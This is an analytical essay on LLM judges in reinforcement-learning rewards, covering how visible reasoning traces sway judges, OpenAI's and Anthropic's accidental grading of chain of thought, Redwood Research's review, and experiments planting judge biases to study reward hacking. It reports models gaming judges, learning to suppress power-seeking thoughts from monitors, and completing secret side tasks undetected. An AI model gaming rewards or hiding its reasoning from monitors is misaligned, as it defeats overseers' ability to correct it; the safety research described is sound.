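Tu and colleagues drew up to 500 questions from each of four datasets: Natural Questions (single facts), HotpotQA (answers that combine several facts), GSM8K (school-level word problems) and MATH500 (competition mathematics). Three Qwen3 models, with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and the much larger DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the answers. Ten models served as judges, though not in every combination. Tu and colleagues class GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as strong judges, and the other seven, from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and GLM-4 families,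 as weak.

Each judge read a question and an answer, with or without the trace that led to it, and never saw a reference answer. It had to reply "certain" if it was sure the answer was correct and "uncertain" if not. A rejection may therefore express doubt rather than a belief that the answer is wrong. Another model determined which answers were correct by comparing them with the datasets' reference answers.

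The study uses four measures. The pass rate is the share of answers that the judge accepts, and alignment is the share of verdicts that match the truth. Overconfidence, $O$, counts wrong answers that the judge accepts, and conservativeness, $C$, counts correct answers that it rejects. The paper defines $O$ and $C$ as shares of the wrong and the correct answers respectively, but its published figures are shares of all answers. If $a$ is the share of answers that are correct, then

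$$\text{pass rate} = a - C + O, \qquad \text{alignment} = 1 - C - O$$

and the judge's actual error rates are $O/(1-a)$ on wrong answers and $C/a$ on correct ones.

### Weak and strong judges

On Natural Questions, 23.2% of Qwen3-8B's answers were correct. The table shows how six of the judges rated them, first without the trace and then with it. The last two columns convert the published shares into rates for wrong and correct answers:

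| Judge | Pass rate | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 57.8% → 88.0% | 50% → 86% | 84% → 96% |
| Qwen3-32B | 79.4% → 83.6% | 75% → 80% | 95% → 94% |
| GLM-4-Z1-32B | 32.2% → 63.6% | 19% → 57% | 75% → 85% |
| GPT-4o | 44.0% → 41.2% | 30% → 29% | 89% → 83% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 55.8% → 35.4% | 45% → 23% | 91% → 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43.0% → 18.8% | 29% → 8% | 91% → 56% |

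When shown the reasoning trace, Qwen3-8B accepted nearly every answer. In 34.0% of all cases, it rejected a wrong answer at first and accepted it after reading the reasoning. Claude did the same in 0.6% of cases, and in 16.6% it withdrew its approval of a wrong answer.

One question was about the identity of the girl in the music video for Green Day's "21 Guns". The reasoning trace placed the song on the wrong album, then gave a consistent account that led to the wrong name. Weak judges can treat that consistency as a sign that the answer is correct, but a judge that can detect the album error has another reason to doubt it.

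Claude's alignment rose from 75.8% to 84.0% with the trace, but more than three-quarters of the answers were wrong, so a judge could gain a lot just by becoming stricter about everything. *Rate or Fate?* recommends measuring the share of correct answers accepted minus the share of wrong answers accepted. On this measure, Claude fell from 62 to 48 points, DeepSeek-V3.1 rose from 46 to 52, and GPT-4o fell from 58 to 54. There were only 116 correct answers, so the changes for DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o could be due to chance. I think Claude became stricter with the trace but no better at telling correct answers from wrong ones. That may still suit a training reward, where accepting wrong answers often does more damage than rejecting correct ones.

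The size of these effects is uncertain. In a different sample of Natural Questions, the trace raised Qwen3-8B's pass rate for answers from the same model only from 53.7% to 61.7%, and its alignment hardly changed. Qwen3-32B's pass rate for the same answers fell from 77.3% to 65.1%. Claude's gain did not recur with answers from Qwen3-14B either. Claude passed 14.0% of them without the trace and 10.4% with it, and its alignment was 77.2% both times. The paper doesn't explain these differences.

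That second sample also tested whether models favour their own reasoning. Qwen3-8B passed 61.4% of answers when it judged each one immediately after writing it, and 61.7% when it acted as an outside judge shown the trace. Knowing that it had written the answer seems to have made little difference.

On mathematics, a high share of correct answers can hide the harm that seeing the traces does to a judge's accuracy. Qwen3-8B solved 94.0% of the GSM8K problems, and when it judged those answers, seeing the traces raised its alignment from 75.2% to 94.6%. A judge that accepted every answer would have scored 94.0%, and Qwen3-8B came close to doing that, accepting 26 of the 30 wrong answers. On a balanced set of 70 correct and 70 wrong answers from MATH500, the trace lowered its alignment from 67.9% to 57.9%. All three strong judges also did worse on this set with the trace. GPT-4o fell from 95.7%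 to 90.0%, and the other two lost one or two points. Only the weak Llama 3.1 8B improved, from 52.9% to 63.6%.

### When a stronger model writes the trace

The advantage of strong judges largely disappeared when DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the answers. On Natural Questions, 46.4% of its answers were correct. Seeing its reasoning traces raised GPT-4o's pass rate from 52.8% to 91.6% and lowered its alignment from 88.0% to 51.6%. Claude's pass rate rose from 48.8% to 69.8%, and the share of wrong answers it accepted rose from 12% to 63%. All six judges in this comparison had an alignment of at least 75% without the traces, but the highest alignment with them was Claude's, at 55.8%.

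Tu and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek-V3.1's traces look plausible and well structured even when the answer is wrong. They did not measure plausibility, but the results of a second study are consistent with their suggestion. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models judge one another's worked solutions without reference answers. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by the weaker Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models often contradict themselves, which is easy to notice, while strong models tend to make one early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reason consistently from it.

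A better judge may not solve this. When Zhou and colleagues used judges to filter the answers of strong models, GPT-4o helped little more than Qwen2.5-7B. Reinforcement learning improves the model while the judge usually stays the same, so a judge that catches most errors at the start of a run could miss many later. However, the study compares different models, not one model at different stages of training. It also always shows the judge the full solution, so it can't separate the effect of seeing the reasoning from the difficulty of the errors.

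One limitation of the Tu study is that its judges gave a one-word verdict without reasoning first. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) finds that judges that reason first are more consistent when superficial features of the answers change, so one-word verdicts may exaggerate the problem. But the judges in *Variation in Verification* did reason first, and they still missed most of the strong models' errors.

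### Fluency and factual accuracy

To find out which features of a trace affect the verdict, Tu and colleagues inserted irrelevant sentences into Qwen3-8B's traces for Natural Questions. To disrupt fluency, they used true statements, for example that the Earth orbits the Sun once every 365 days. To reduce factual accuracy as well, they made the statements false, changing 365 days to 100. The answers stayed the same, and 44.8% of them were correct. The table gives the pass rates:

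| Judge | Original trace | True sentences at the start | True sentences at the end | False sentences at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 91.0% | 61.0% | 86.0% | 47.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97.2% | 92.8% | 95.4% | 95.2% |
| GPT-4o | 48.6% | 18.4% | 39.2% | 23.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 24.4% | 1.0% | 1.8% | 0.0% |

Adding true but irrelevant sentences at the start of the trace lowered the pass rates of Qwen3-8B and GPT-4o by about 30 points each. Making the sentences false lowered Qwen3-8B's pass rate by another 13 points but raised GPT-4o's by 5. GPT-4o's pass rate was lower, between 7.8% and 13.4%, in versions with fewer false statements, so there is no steady trend. Relevance seems to have mattered more than truth. DeepSeek-V3.1 was already too strict with the original traces, passing only 24.4% of the answers, and it passed 1.0% when the traces began with true but irrelevant sentences.

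These tests are narrower than their labels suggest. The first measures coherence rather than fluency, because each inserted sentence is fluent on its own. The second doesn't show whether judges notice a false step that leads to the answer, because the false statements play no part in the argument. The paper also gives only pass rates for these tests, so it is unclear whether the judges rejected the wrong answers first.

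Other studies confirm that presentation affects verdicts. *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2025) found that phrases that merely imitate deliberation can change which of two answers a judge chooses, even if the judge is a reasoning model. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) found that changing only the reasoning style in web tasks can raise the judged success rate while true success stays nearly the same.

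### What a visible trace does in a composite reward

In a composite reward, a code check can determine whether the answer is correct, so the judge's mistakes about correctness matter less. The check would also rule out the worst outcome, such as the one reported in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025), where a training run collapsed into empty openings that its judge accepted. But if the judge sees the trace, its share of the reward can still depend on how the reasoning sounds.

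Suppose four rollouts reach the same correct output by different reasoning. A consistent judge that sees only the output gives all four the same score, so their advantages are zero. If the judge sees the traces and accepts three of them, the advantages are 0.58 for those three and −1.73 for the fourth. The judge's weight $\lambda$ cancels, as it does whenever the code check gives every rollout in a group the same score, and the whole update depends on the traces. If the judge rejected the fourth trace for a false step, this is what the developer wanted. If it rejected the trace for an irrelevant aside or for sounding less sure, training favours a way of writing. A gate only stops rollouts that fail the code check from earning points for persuasive traces, so it makes no difference here, where all four pass.

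In GRPO, a judge does harm when its verdicts differ between rollouts for the wrong reasons. A high pass rate alone isn't harmful, because a judge that accepts every rollout adds the same amount to each reward, which GRPO then subtracts. GPT-4o's verdicts on DeepSeek-V3.1's answers give a rough idea of how large the problem can be. Without the reasoning trace, GPT-4o accepted 94% of the correct answers and 17% of the wrong ones, and correctness accounted for 59% of the variance in its verdicts. With the trace, it accepted 97% and 87%, and correctness accounted for 3%. The remaining variance could come from the style of the traces, differences between questions, or chance. These figures don't carry over directly to GRPO, which compares rollouts for the same question.

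Training on a code check may also make a judge's verdicts less informative over time, even if the judge and its prompt stay the same. As the model gets better at the task, its traces probably come to resemble those of a stronger model. If judges respond to these traces as they did to DeepSeek-V3.1's, their verdicts would become less informative. A judge that sees only the output would avoid at least the part of this effect that comes from the trace. None of these studies trained a model to test the idea, and a judge's errors don't carry over into training one for one. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue, 2026) found that a wrongly rewarded answer affected only its own question, while wrong rejections within one category spread to new questions of that kind.

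### Whether to show the trace

The best argument for showing the judge the trace is that a code check rewards a lucky or remembered answer as much as a soundly derived one. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, studied a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model trained only on answer correctness. Some of its solutions jumped to the correct result without deriving it. When the model had to answer those problems without reasoning, the correct answer was among its 64 most likely guesses for 83% of them, compared with 63% for problems with other kinds of flawed solution. The model had probably memorised some of these answers.

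Mang and colleagues then trained with a grading model that scored the whole solution against a rubric for each problem. Such jumps became 71% less frequent. The model solved 62.6% of the 2024 AIME problems with sound reasoning at least once in 1,024 attempts, compared with 26.7% after training on answers alone. Because these are training results, they are stronger evidence for showing the reasoning than any comparison of verdicts. *SAIL-RL* (2025) applies the same idea to a composite reward. It multiplies a score for the quality of the thinking by the correctness of the answer, so a correct guess with empty reasoning gets zero from that product.

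The training evidence against showing a judge the reasoning comes from *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*. Rubrics often credit visible effort, such as checking a result again, and a model can do more of this without improving its answers. Under an older rubric reward, 48.1% of rollouts on the 2025 AIME problems kept rewriting and rechecking their steps, often without finishing. The paper's own reward, which combines answer and format checks with a judge's verdict on each step, reduced this to 26.5%.

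Judges also have trouble telling which reasoning steps matter. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured how much each step mattered by restarting the model many times before and after it. Two self-checks in one trace read almost alike, but the first had no effect on the model's chance of reaching its final answer and the second raised it from about 52% to 94%. Capable judges identified the important steps better than a simple baseline, though far from perfectly. Even a specially trained judge did poorly on responses with correct answers, which are the only ones a judge scores under a gate. A judge that only looks for errors would be less affected, because an unimportant step can still be sound.

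Tu and colleagues add two objections. First, flawed reasoning can lead to a correct answer, and a judge that has to assess the answer should not reject it because of the reasoning. A code check reduces this problem, because a correct answer still earns part of the reward if the reward is a sum or gated, though not if it is a product. Second, a judge that cannot tell whether an answer is correct is unlikely to assess the reasoning reliably, since this means verifying many steps. A code check does not help with that, but a reference solution, like the one Tan and colleagues gave their judge, might.

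Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what developers want the judge to score. If the judge scores the tone or clarity of the output, the trace mostly gives it more ways to err, so I would hide it. If it scores the reasoning, it has to see some reasoning, but not necessarily the private trace. The models in *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* wrote their steps in the response, where a user could read them too. A developer who hides the trace also has to make sure the software removes it, because graders in some real training runs saw the reasoning by mistake.

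## Training runs in which graders saw the reasoning by mistake

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that they had by mistake let judges see the reasoning trace in some training tasks for released models. Developers avoid grading the trace because a model that loses reward for what it writes there may learn to leave the thought out but keep the behaviour, which makes the trace less useful for catching misbehaviour.

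### What reached the reward

OpenAI showed an early draft of its account to Redwood Research, an AI safety group, which published its assessment as *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* ("CoT" means chain of thought). During part of the reinforcement learning for several recent models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Instant, some of the judges could read the models' reasoning. OpenAI discovered this when it built a system to detect such cases and ran it over past training runs. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected judge scored 1.5% of the rollouts. Its scores fed into the reward, but Redwood does not describe the reward's other components, so it is unclear how much of the reward came from code.

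Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) attributes the exposure of reasoning traces to a technical error in some training environments, the tasks in which a model practises and earns rewards. In about 8% of the rollouts for Claude Mythos Preview, the error gave the programs that compute the reward access to the traces. The affected areas were operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and engineering tasks. In some cases the traces also reached preference models, which are trained to predict which responses people would prefer. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

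Showing graders the reasoning went against Anthropic's stated practice. In December 2025, Anthropic had added a paragraph to the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, which describes the model's evaluations, to clarify that the company still did not train on the chain of thought (Anthropic, 2025).

Redwood's review applies the 8% figure to all three Claude models, but that is out of date. Anthropic published new estimates in August in its *Risk Report* (2026), which Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Anthropic Risk Report*. The share fell to 5.1% for Mythos Preview and 0.2% for Opus 4.6, but the list of affected models now also includes Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Mowshowitz describes the figures as lower bounds. Anthropic also admits that it had earlier believed almost all the leaks were gone, but found more on further analysis.

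The effect of an exposed reasoning trace depends on the type of grader. The trace doesn't affect a unit test that runs the submitted program. An answer matcher that searches the whole text might find the right number in the trace and pass a rollout whose final answer is wrong. The score from a preference model or a judge can depend on anything in the text, including how confident or alarming the reasoning sounds. Preference models read the traces in only some of Anthropic's cases, so the share of rollouts in which style could have affected the reward is probably well below the published figures.

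### How hard the leaks were to find

Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* argues that Anthropic should have noticed the error in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 within a few hours of work. Someone could have read the exact input to the reward calculation for 100 random rollouts. If a share $p$ of rollouts leaks the trace, the chance that a sample of 100 contains at least one leak is $1-(1-p)^{100}$. The table applies this to the published shares, and adds the sample size that gives a 95% chance:

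| Model | Share affected | Chance of a leak among 100 | Sample for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview (April estimate) | 8% | 99.98% | 36 |
| Mythos Preview (August estimate) | 5.1% | 99.5% | 58 |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 2.7% | 94% | 110 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 1.5% | 78% | 199 |
| Opus 4.7 | 1.4% | 76% | 213 |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.27% | 24% | about 1,100 |
| Opus 4.6 | 0.2% | 18% | about 1,500 |

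Redwood wrote before the August estimates and assumed a share of 8%. At a share of 0.2%, the audit would probably have missed the leak in Opus 4.6, so that error was harder to catch than Redwood assumed. Redwood's criticism is stronger for Mythos Preview, where checking 100 inputs would almost certainly have revealed the leak.

Redwood also describes an earlier error in training Opus 4.6 that showed graders the reasoning in less than 0.01% of samples. A random audit would need to check about 30,000 inputs to find a leak that rare. The leak might still have affected the model, since the exposed samples were concentrated near the end of training.

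Random sampling is probably the wrong way to look for these errors, because a leak is usually specific to one environment. Reading one input from each environment would reveal the leak, however rarely that environment comes up, as long as it affects every rollout there.

Redwood's other proposed check can run automatically. A program changes the trace, leaves the rest of the rollout alone and computes the reward again. If the reward changes by more than the scorer's usual random variation, the trace is affecting it. Redwood estimates that a reasonably reliable process for catching faulty environments would have taken a couple of person-weeks to build. However, this check only detects whether the trace affects the reward, so it would usually miss a judge that receives every trace but reacts to one in a thousand. Reading the judge's inputs would immediately show that it had access to the traces.

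Leaks are also hard to notice from outside the company. In the same article, Redwood praised OpenAI for apparently keeping reasoning traces out of the reward, partly because OpenAI's models seemed quite willing to describe their bad intentions in the traces. OpenAI disclosed its own leak after that article.

### OpenAI's evidence that little changed

OpenAI concluded that the exposure probably had no substantial effect on monitorability, which is roughly how well a reader of the traces can tell what the model is doing. Redwood reviews two lines of evidence for this conclusion.

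First, seeing the trace had no easily measured effect on the judge's scores. OpenAI compared a judge that saw the traces with one that did not. They agreed about as often as two judges that saw no traces and had slightly different prompts. So the large effects of visible reasoning that Tu and colleagues found in their experiments don't seem to have occurred here.

A monitorability score also stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. For GPT-5.4 Instant, OpenAI repeated the training and found the score unaffected. A repeated run is more informative, because a score can stay level during training even if it would otherwise have risen. OpenAI did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

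Redwood considers this moderately strong evidence because it rules out a huge effect, which had been plausible beforehand. But the comparison of judges has a weakness that more data would not fix. The benchmark is the disagreement between two differently worded judges, and it already includes an effect of wording about as large as the effect OpenAI was looking for. Redwood supposes that these two judges might disagree on 3% of rollouts, partly by chance and partly because of the wording. If the judge with the trace also disagrees with its counterpart on 3%, then 2 points could be chance and 1 point could be the trace.

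The two kinds of disagreement also affect training differently. If a change of wording raises some scores and lowers others for reasons unrelated to the trace, these effects mostly average out over a long run. But if the judge lowers a rollout's score whenever the trace contains a particular kind of thought, each occurrence pushes the model in the same direction. Two judges can agree 97% of the time in either case, so the agreement rate alone doesn't distinguish them.

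### A rare effect that passes both tests

Redwood describes a scenario that would fit all the published evidence. In this scenario, the model mentions in its trace that it wants power for itself in 0.1% of the affected rollouts, and the judge lowers the reward only in those rollouts. Over the run, the model learns to stop mentioning this goal. The judge's average scores hardly change, and the monitorability score stays the same because the traces are otherwise unchanged.

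The scenario involves 1.5% × 0.1% of all rollouts, or 1.5 in 100,000. (Redwood's review gives this product as 1.5e-4, which is ten times too high.) OpenAI staff told Redwood that they thought the scenario was unlikely but could not share their reasons. They may have read enough traces, or had models search enough of them, to know that such statements did not occur at this rate.

A second possibility is that the judge mostly ignores the trace, but in 1% of rollouts the trace shifts the judge's score by one point on a ten-point scale. Redwood thinks this would be harder to spot in the judge's scores, but that a shift large enough to be dangerous would probably also show up in the monitorability score.

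### How many gradings it would take

The obvious way to look for a rare effect is to grade each rollout twice, once with the trace and once without, and average the differences. On a reward scale of 0 to 1, if 0.1% of rollouts drop from 1 to 0 when the judge sees the trace, the mean falls by 0.001.

The number of pairs needed depends on how much the two gradings differ for unrelated reasons. A standard deviation of 0.2 for the paired differences is a reasonable guess. It is what we would get if the two gradings gave opposite verdicts, one full reward and one zero, on 4% of rollouts, close to the 3% that Redwood supposes. To have an 80% chance of detecting a shift $d$ at the usual 5% significance level, with standard deviation $s$, the number of pairs must be

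$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\, s^2}{d^2} \approx \frac{7.85 \times 0.2^2}{0.001^2} \approx 314{,}000$$

That means about 628,000 gradings. A large developer could afford this, but it is far more than anyone would run as a routine check. If 1% of rollouts lost their whole reward, the shift would be ten times larger, and about 3,100 pairs would be enough.

Redwood's second possibility is about as hard to detect as the first. If 1% of rollouts lose roughly a tenth of the reward scale, the mean again shifts by about 0.001. If the trace raises some scores and lowers others, the shifts can cancel, and then no number of pairs will reveal the effect in the average.

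Redwood asks OpenAI to publish the average difference between the two kinds of judge, taken over several prompt wordings and divided by the standard deviation of the reward. Averaging over wordings would deal with the flaw in the agreement test. It would do little to reveal a rare effect, because the average would still include all the rollouts that the judge treats normally.

A targeted search needs far fewer pairs. Suppose a keyword search or another model flags every trace that might mention a desire for power, and one in ten flagged traces does mention it. The mean shift among the flagged rollouts is then 0.1 instead of 0.001. The standard deviation also rises, to about 0.36, because a few rollouts lose their whole reward while most are unaffected. About 100 pairs are enough, and at these rates a search of about 10,000 traces would supply them. The search should cover rollouts from early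 in the run, because the model may later have learned to leave such thoughts out of its traces.

Researchers can also insert a sentence about wanting power into ordinary traces and see whether the judge lowers the score. This requires only a handful of gradings and no natural examples, but it doesn't measure how often the model would have written such a sentence.

Both methods require the developer to guess what the judge might react to, and some reactions are easy to overlook. When Anthropic tested a key component of its training monitor on realistic exploits, the component caught about 90% of them often enough to count as a severe issue. It did not reliably catch one exploit in which the model stated a wrong answer so confidently that a grading model accepted it.

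### Whether so little pressure could matter

A reward effect too small to measure could still change the model, because frontier training runs are so long. Redwood guesses that the run for GPT-5.4 Thinking might have involved ten trillion tokens. A share of 1.5 in 100,000 would then be 150 million tokens. If a rollout averaged 10,000 tokens (an invented figure), the judge would have punished the same kind of thought roughly 15,000 times.

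Redwood argues that even after scaling down by a factor of 1.5e-4, the run may have contained more reinforcement learning than almost any published study of how quickly training damages monitorability. That factor is correct if 1% of the affected rollouts change, which is the figure Redwood uses to estimate up to 1.5 billion affected tokens. For the 0.1% scenario, the correct factor is ten times smaller, which weakens the comparison.

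OpenAI ran experiments to see how much grading of the trace it takes to change how a model reasons. Various amounts of grading did not noticeably change the properties it measured, which included how confident the reasoning sounds. All but one experiment involved more affected samples than any of the released models. Redwood finds this evidence compelling for those properties, and it is reassuring about one of the more likely unintended channels in a composite reward. It is less informative about a habit that appears in one trace in a thousand, which training might remove at a different speed. Redwood would like OpenAI to repeat the experiments with such habits.

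Redwood assumes that the size of the effect on the reward and the amount of training trade off linearly. Under this assumption, if the trace accounts for a ten-thousandth of the reward's standard deviation, training on $N$ rollouts changes the trace about as much as training on $N/10{,}000$ rollouts in which the trace accounts for all of it. Redwood notes that simple policy gradients with small learning rates would behave this way.

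The assumption could fail badly under GRPO, which scales up tiny differences when the rewards in a group are otherwise equal. If the judge takes a hundredth of a point off one rollout in such a group because of its trace, the update is the same as if that rollout had lost its entire reward. Redwood does not say which algorithm OpenAI used, so this may not apply to GPT-5.4 Thinking. But a developer who uses GRPO should measure how the trace affects advantages as well as rewards.

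### Redwood's verdict on OpenAI

Redwood mostly agrees with OpenAI's conclusion. Its reviewer writes that the evidence removed 80% of the extra concern about deploying these models that news of the exposure would otherwise have caused. The reviewer estimates perhaps a 3% chance that training taught the models to suppress mentions of power-seeking goals or other worrying things.

Even then, Redwood expects the traces to reveal most attempts to do something harmful, because a model usually has to reason about an action to carry it out. But researchers would lose evidence about the model's goals that they might otherwise have noticed and studied. Such a model could also pass its habits on to later models trained on its outputs.

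This verdict depends on some trust in OpenAI. Redwood says the post would not convince a reader who suspected the company of reporting selectively, because several of the post's assurances rest on unpublished evidence. OpenAI did add answers to Redwood's most important questions after seeing a first version of the review.

### Signs of an effect in Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic has more reason to think that its error mattered. In its April assessment, the company was unsure whether the exposure had affected how Mythos Preview reasons, but thought it plausible. One of its tests, SHADE-Arena, gives the model a secret side task to complete without being noticed. In transcripts with long reasoning traces, Mythos Preview succeeded undetected about 3.8% of the time, compared with about 0% for earlier models. Anthropic took this as a modest but notable improvement in the model's control over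 what it writes in its trace. By August, according to Mowshowitz, the company believed that the exposure had made Mythos Preview substantially harder to monitor, though it saw no sign that the traces had become less faithful.

The SHADE-Arena result alone is weak evidence for this. Mythos Preview is much more capable than its predecessors, and a more capable model might be better at keeping a secret regardless of how it was rewarded. Training a second copy without the leak would settle the question, but that is very expensive at this scale.

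A reader's comment under Redwood's article suggests an easier comparison. The leak was confined to three areas, so researchers could test whether Mythos Preview controls its traces differently there than in software engineering. A difference would suggest that the exposure mattered, unless earlier models showed it too. If there were no difference, the habit might still have spread from the affected areas to the rest.

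Accidental exposure may not be the main reason that traces become less informative. In the same article, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood guesses that Claude models reveal much less of their reasoning than OpenAI's models do, largely because Anthropic's training has in effect put pressure on the trace in other ways. Claude does not sharply separate its trace from its output and sometimes does its thinking in the output, which the judge is meant to grade. What Claude learns from that grading can carry over to the trace.

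A model can also pick up habits from earlier models. Anthropic writes that Mythos Preview learned early in its training from transcripts of earlier models, which had learned from still earlier ones. The first models in this chain had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. So even if a developer prevents graders from seeing any reasoning in a new run, the model could start that run having already learned to write for a judge.

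## Planting known biases in a judge and watching training find them

When OpenAI and Anthropic looked for the effects of their leaks, they did not know what the judges had reacted to or when a model might have begun to adapt. An experimenter can avoid both problems by giving a judge a known preference and recording how the model changes during training. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test environment for this, called CHERRL. Reward hacking means raising the reward without doing the task any better.

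### A rubric score plus a planted bonus

In CHERRL, one judge scores each response against a rubric, which gives a clean score $J$ between 0 and 1. Another judge looks for a single planted feature and returns $b = 1$ if it finds the feature and $b = 0$ if it doesn't. The reward is

$$R = J + \alpha b$$

This has the form of an additive composite, with one graded part and one yes-or-no part, but language models compute both, so there is no code check. The score $J$ is clean only in that it contains no planted bonus, and its judge may have biases of its own. Two of the researchers scored responses from 24 training steps by hand, and their scores differed from the judge's by an average of 0.095.

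Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO and used Qwen3.5-27B for both judges. The prompts came from VerInstruct, the instruction-following set that Peng and colleagues built for VerIF, and from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics. On each dataset they trained once without a bonus and once for each of four planted biases, with $\alpha = 0.5$:

- lexical: certain words, such as "empower" on VerInstruct or closings with "feel free" on HealthBench
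- tone: blessings and reassuring closing phrases
- self-praise: statements that commend the response itself
- format: a response built in three explicit parts

Similar preferences arise without anyone planting them. He and colleagues saw a model learn to certify its own responses in ordinary training, and OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how models from GPT-5.1 onwards mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often. According to *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a report from the AI safety organisation MIRI, the cause was a reward model that OpenAI had built to encourage a "Nerdy" persona. It scored outputs that mentioned such creatures higher than similar outputs that didn't.

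### When the feature takes hold

Wang and colleagues use two signals to date the onset of hacking. One is the average gap between the full reward and the clean score. Since the two differ only by the bonus, the gap at step $t$ is

$$G(t) = \alpha \times (\text{share of outputs that earn the bonus})$$

At $\alpha = 0.5$, a gap of 0.10 therefore means that 20% of outputs earn the bonus. The other signal is the share of high-scoring outputs in which a fixed text rule finds the feature. The onset is the earliest step at which both signals, smoothed over five steps, reach their thresholds. The researchers tried three thresholds for the gap (0.08, 0.10 and 0.12) and four for the share (15% to 30%), and reported the most common onset among the 12 combinations.

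This definition does not require the clean score to fall, so onset means only that the feature has become fairly common. The two signals also overlap. An output counts as high-scoring if its reward is at least 0.99, which requires a clean score of 0.99 without the bonus but only 0.49 with it, so outputs with the feature are overrepresented in the high-scoring set.

Six of the eight runs with a bonus showed hacking, starting between step 68 and step 478. The tone bias on VerInstruct and the format bias on HealthBench never took hold. Wang and colleagues suggest that these features are so rare in those tasks that the model would have needed much longer to discover them. The table shows the onsets and the final scores on a benchmark close to the training task, which was IFBench for VerInstruct:

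| Dataset | Planted bias | Onset | Range over thresholds | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | (before training) | | | 31.7 |
| | none | | | 33.3 |
| | lexical | 116 | 115–161 | 27.3 |
| | format | 301 | 301–443 | 27.3 |
| | self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 23.7 |
| HealthBench | (before training) | | | 42.8 |
| | none | | | 47.4 |
| | tone | 68 | 68–79 | 43.2 |
| | lexical | 91 | 91–95 | 44.4 |
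| | self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 36.1 |

With the self-praise bias, the model ended at 36.1 on HealthBench, more than 11 points below the run without a bonus and well below its own starting point. Self-praise took hold last and did the most damage on both datasets, so a bias that takes hold late can still do serious damage.

A general benchmark can miss this damage. On Arena-Hard, where a language model compares pairs of responses, the VerInstruct model with the self-praise bias scored 10.5, while the model trained without a bonus scored 8.5. Wang and colleagues suspect that the evaluating model favors some of the same habits, which would also make outside judges less useful for detecting the damage.

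### Features that already accompany success

Some features took hold about 400 steps before others. Wang and colleagues think the timing depends on how often a feature already accompanies good work, and they measure this with an odds ratio over the first 60 steps, before any run showed hacking. An output counts as successful if its clean score is above 0.5. Suppose 1,000 early outputs divide as follows:

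| Output | With the feature | Without it | Odds of the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| successful | 80 | 320 | 0.25 |
| unsuccessful | 60 | 540 | 0.11 |

The odds ratio is 0.25 divided by 0.11, or 2.25 using the unrounded values. A value above 1 means that the feature is more common in successful outputs than in failed ones. Here, 57% of outputs with the feature succeed, compared with 37% of those without it, so training on the clean score alone would tend to make the feature more frequent. That would give the bonus more outputs to reinforce, so the two parts would interact even though the reward only adds them.

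On VerInstruct, the odds ratios were 1.09 for the lexical bias, 0.86 for format and 0.53 for self-praise. On HealthBench, they were 1.02 for tone, 0.91 for lexical and 0.57 for self-praise. In both datasets, the biases with higher ratios took hold earlier, but with only three biases per dataset, both orders would match by chance one time in 36. The pattern also does not hold across datasets, since the lexical bias on VerInstruct had the highest ratio but took hold later than the tone and lexical biases on HealthBench.

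CHERRL has one run per setting, so small differences in onset are unreliable. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) collected 325 runs in which models could cheat on code checks for programming problems, and defined onset as the step at which half the rollouts cheat. For each of eight training recipes, they compared the median onset of five runs with that of five more, and the two medians differed by 24% on average. The tone and lexical biases on HealthBench had onsets at steps 68 and 91, and their order could easily reverse in a repeat. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the later onset of self-praise, at step 460.

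Another weakness of the odds ratio is that it pools outputs from different prompts, while GRPO compares only rollouts for the same prompt. Suppose 80% of outputs on easy prompts succeed and 30% contain a friendly closing, compared with 20% and 10% on hard prompts. Even if the closing is unrelated to success within each kind of prompt, pooling equal numbers of both gives an odds ratio of 2.2. GRPO would not favour the closing in that case. Calculating the ratio within each prompt's group would fix this.

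CHERRL also doesn't separate the odds ratio from how often a feature appears at the start of training, and that frequency could explain the same order. *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), from Prime Intellect, a company that provides tools for reinforcement learning, reports runs in which a small Llama model wrote stories about an ancient forest and earned a bonus for using one hidden word. "Forgotten" appeared in 7.8% of stories at the start and in half of them after 11 steps. "Copper" started at 0.31% and took 45 steps to reach half, and "Tuesday" started at 0.16% and had almost reached half by step 100. However, Deng and colleagues found that a model that cheated more at the start could take longer to reach the point where cheating dominates, so starting frequency isn't the whole explanation either.

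### The slow format bias and the size of the bonus

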